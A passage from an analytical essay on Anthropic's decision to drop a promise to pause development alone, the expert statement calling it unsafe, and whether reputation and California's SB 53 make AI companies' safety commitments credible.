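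OpenAI had already reserved some of the same freedom in its April 2025 framework, where it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By the spring of 2026, therefore, neither company was firmly committed to holding back alone, but OpenAI held back alone twice that year. IT Pro reported that Anthropic also interrupted some model testing after its own hacking incidents and resumed it under new security rules. A company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to.

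Customers did not visibly punish Anthropic for dropping the promise. In the same month, it refused the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US App Store. The refusal was easy to understand, while few people can have read the long policy document or noticed that one commitment had been removed.

On 18 November, experts called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. According to The Next Web, the statement's main charge was that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision in February. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

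The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, which makes the statement harder to dismiss as the work of one faction. It also makes it less clear what they want from Anthropic. A safety researcher may want the company to slow down, while an advocate of faster development may want it to stop issuing warnings. Anthropic could satisfy the second group without making anything safer.

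It was too early in December to measure the statement's effect on customers. Visits to Claude's website had peaked in October, before the statement appeared. On 14 November Pandey reported that Anthropic's projected valuation for its planned share sale was about $600 billion below what investors had imagined a few months earlier. The statement came four days after that report, so it cannot have caused the fall. The Federal Trade Commission's demand for documents was older still.

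### What a good name allows

Anthropic's reputation for safety is collateral in Klein and Leffler's sense, so it should put Anthropic under more pressure than its rivals to avoid an accident.

A good reputation can make it easier for a company to loosen a promise, because customers who trust the company are less likely to check its policies and may accept its explanation more readily. If xAI had dropped the same commitment for the same reason, many people would probably have assumed that it only wanted to move faster.

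The events of February suggest that Anthropic's reputation restrained it where customers were paying attention and the limit was easy to understand. Few customers were paying attention to its promise to pause. Anthropic gave up government business to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons, which cost it far more than a public statement would have. It may have done so from conviction, in which case its good reputation was more a result of its conduct than a cause of it.

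The experts' criticism came nine months later, but it could still matter. Anthropic recruits researchers who care about safety, and they are more likely than ordinary customers to know what the old policy said. If they refuse to join or decide to leave, the decision will harm the company in a way that app downloads don't measure.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking a promise can lead to a fine as well as embarrassment. This makes their promises more credible, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. There is no evidence that this motivated Anthropic in February. A law that also set minimum requirements for the frameworks would leave companies less room to weaken them.
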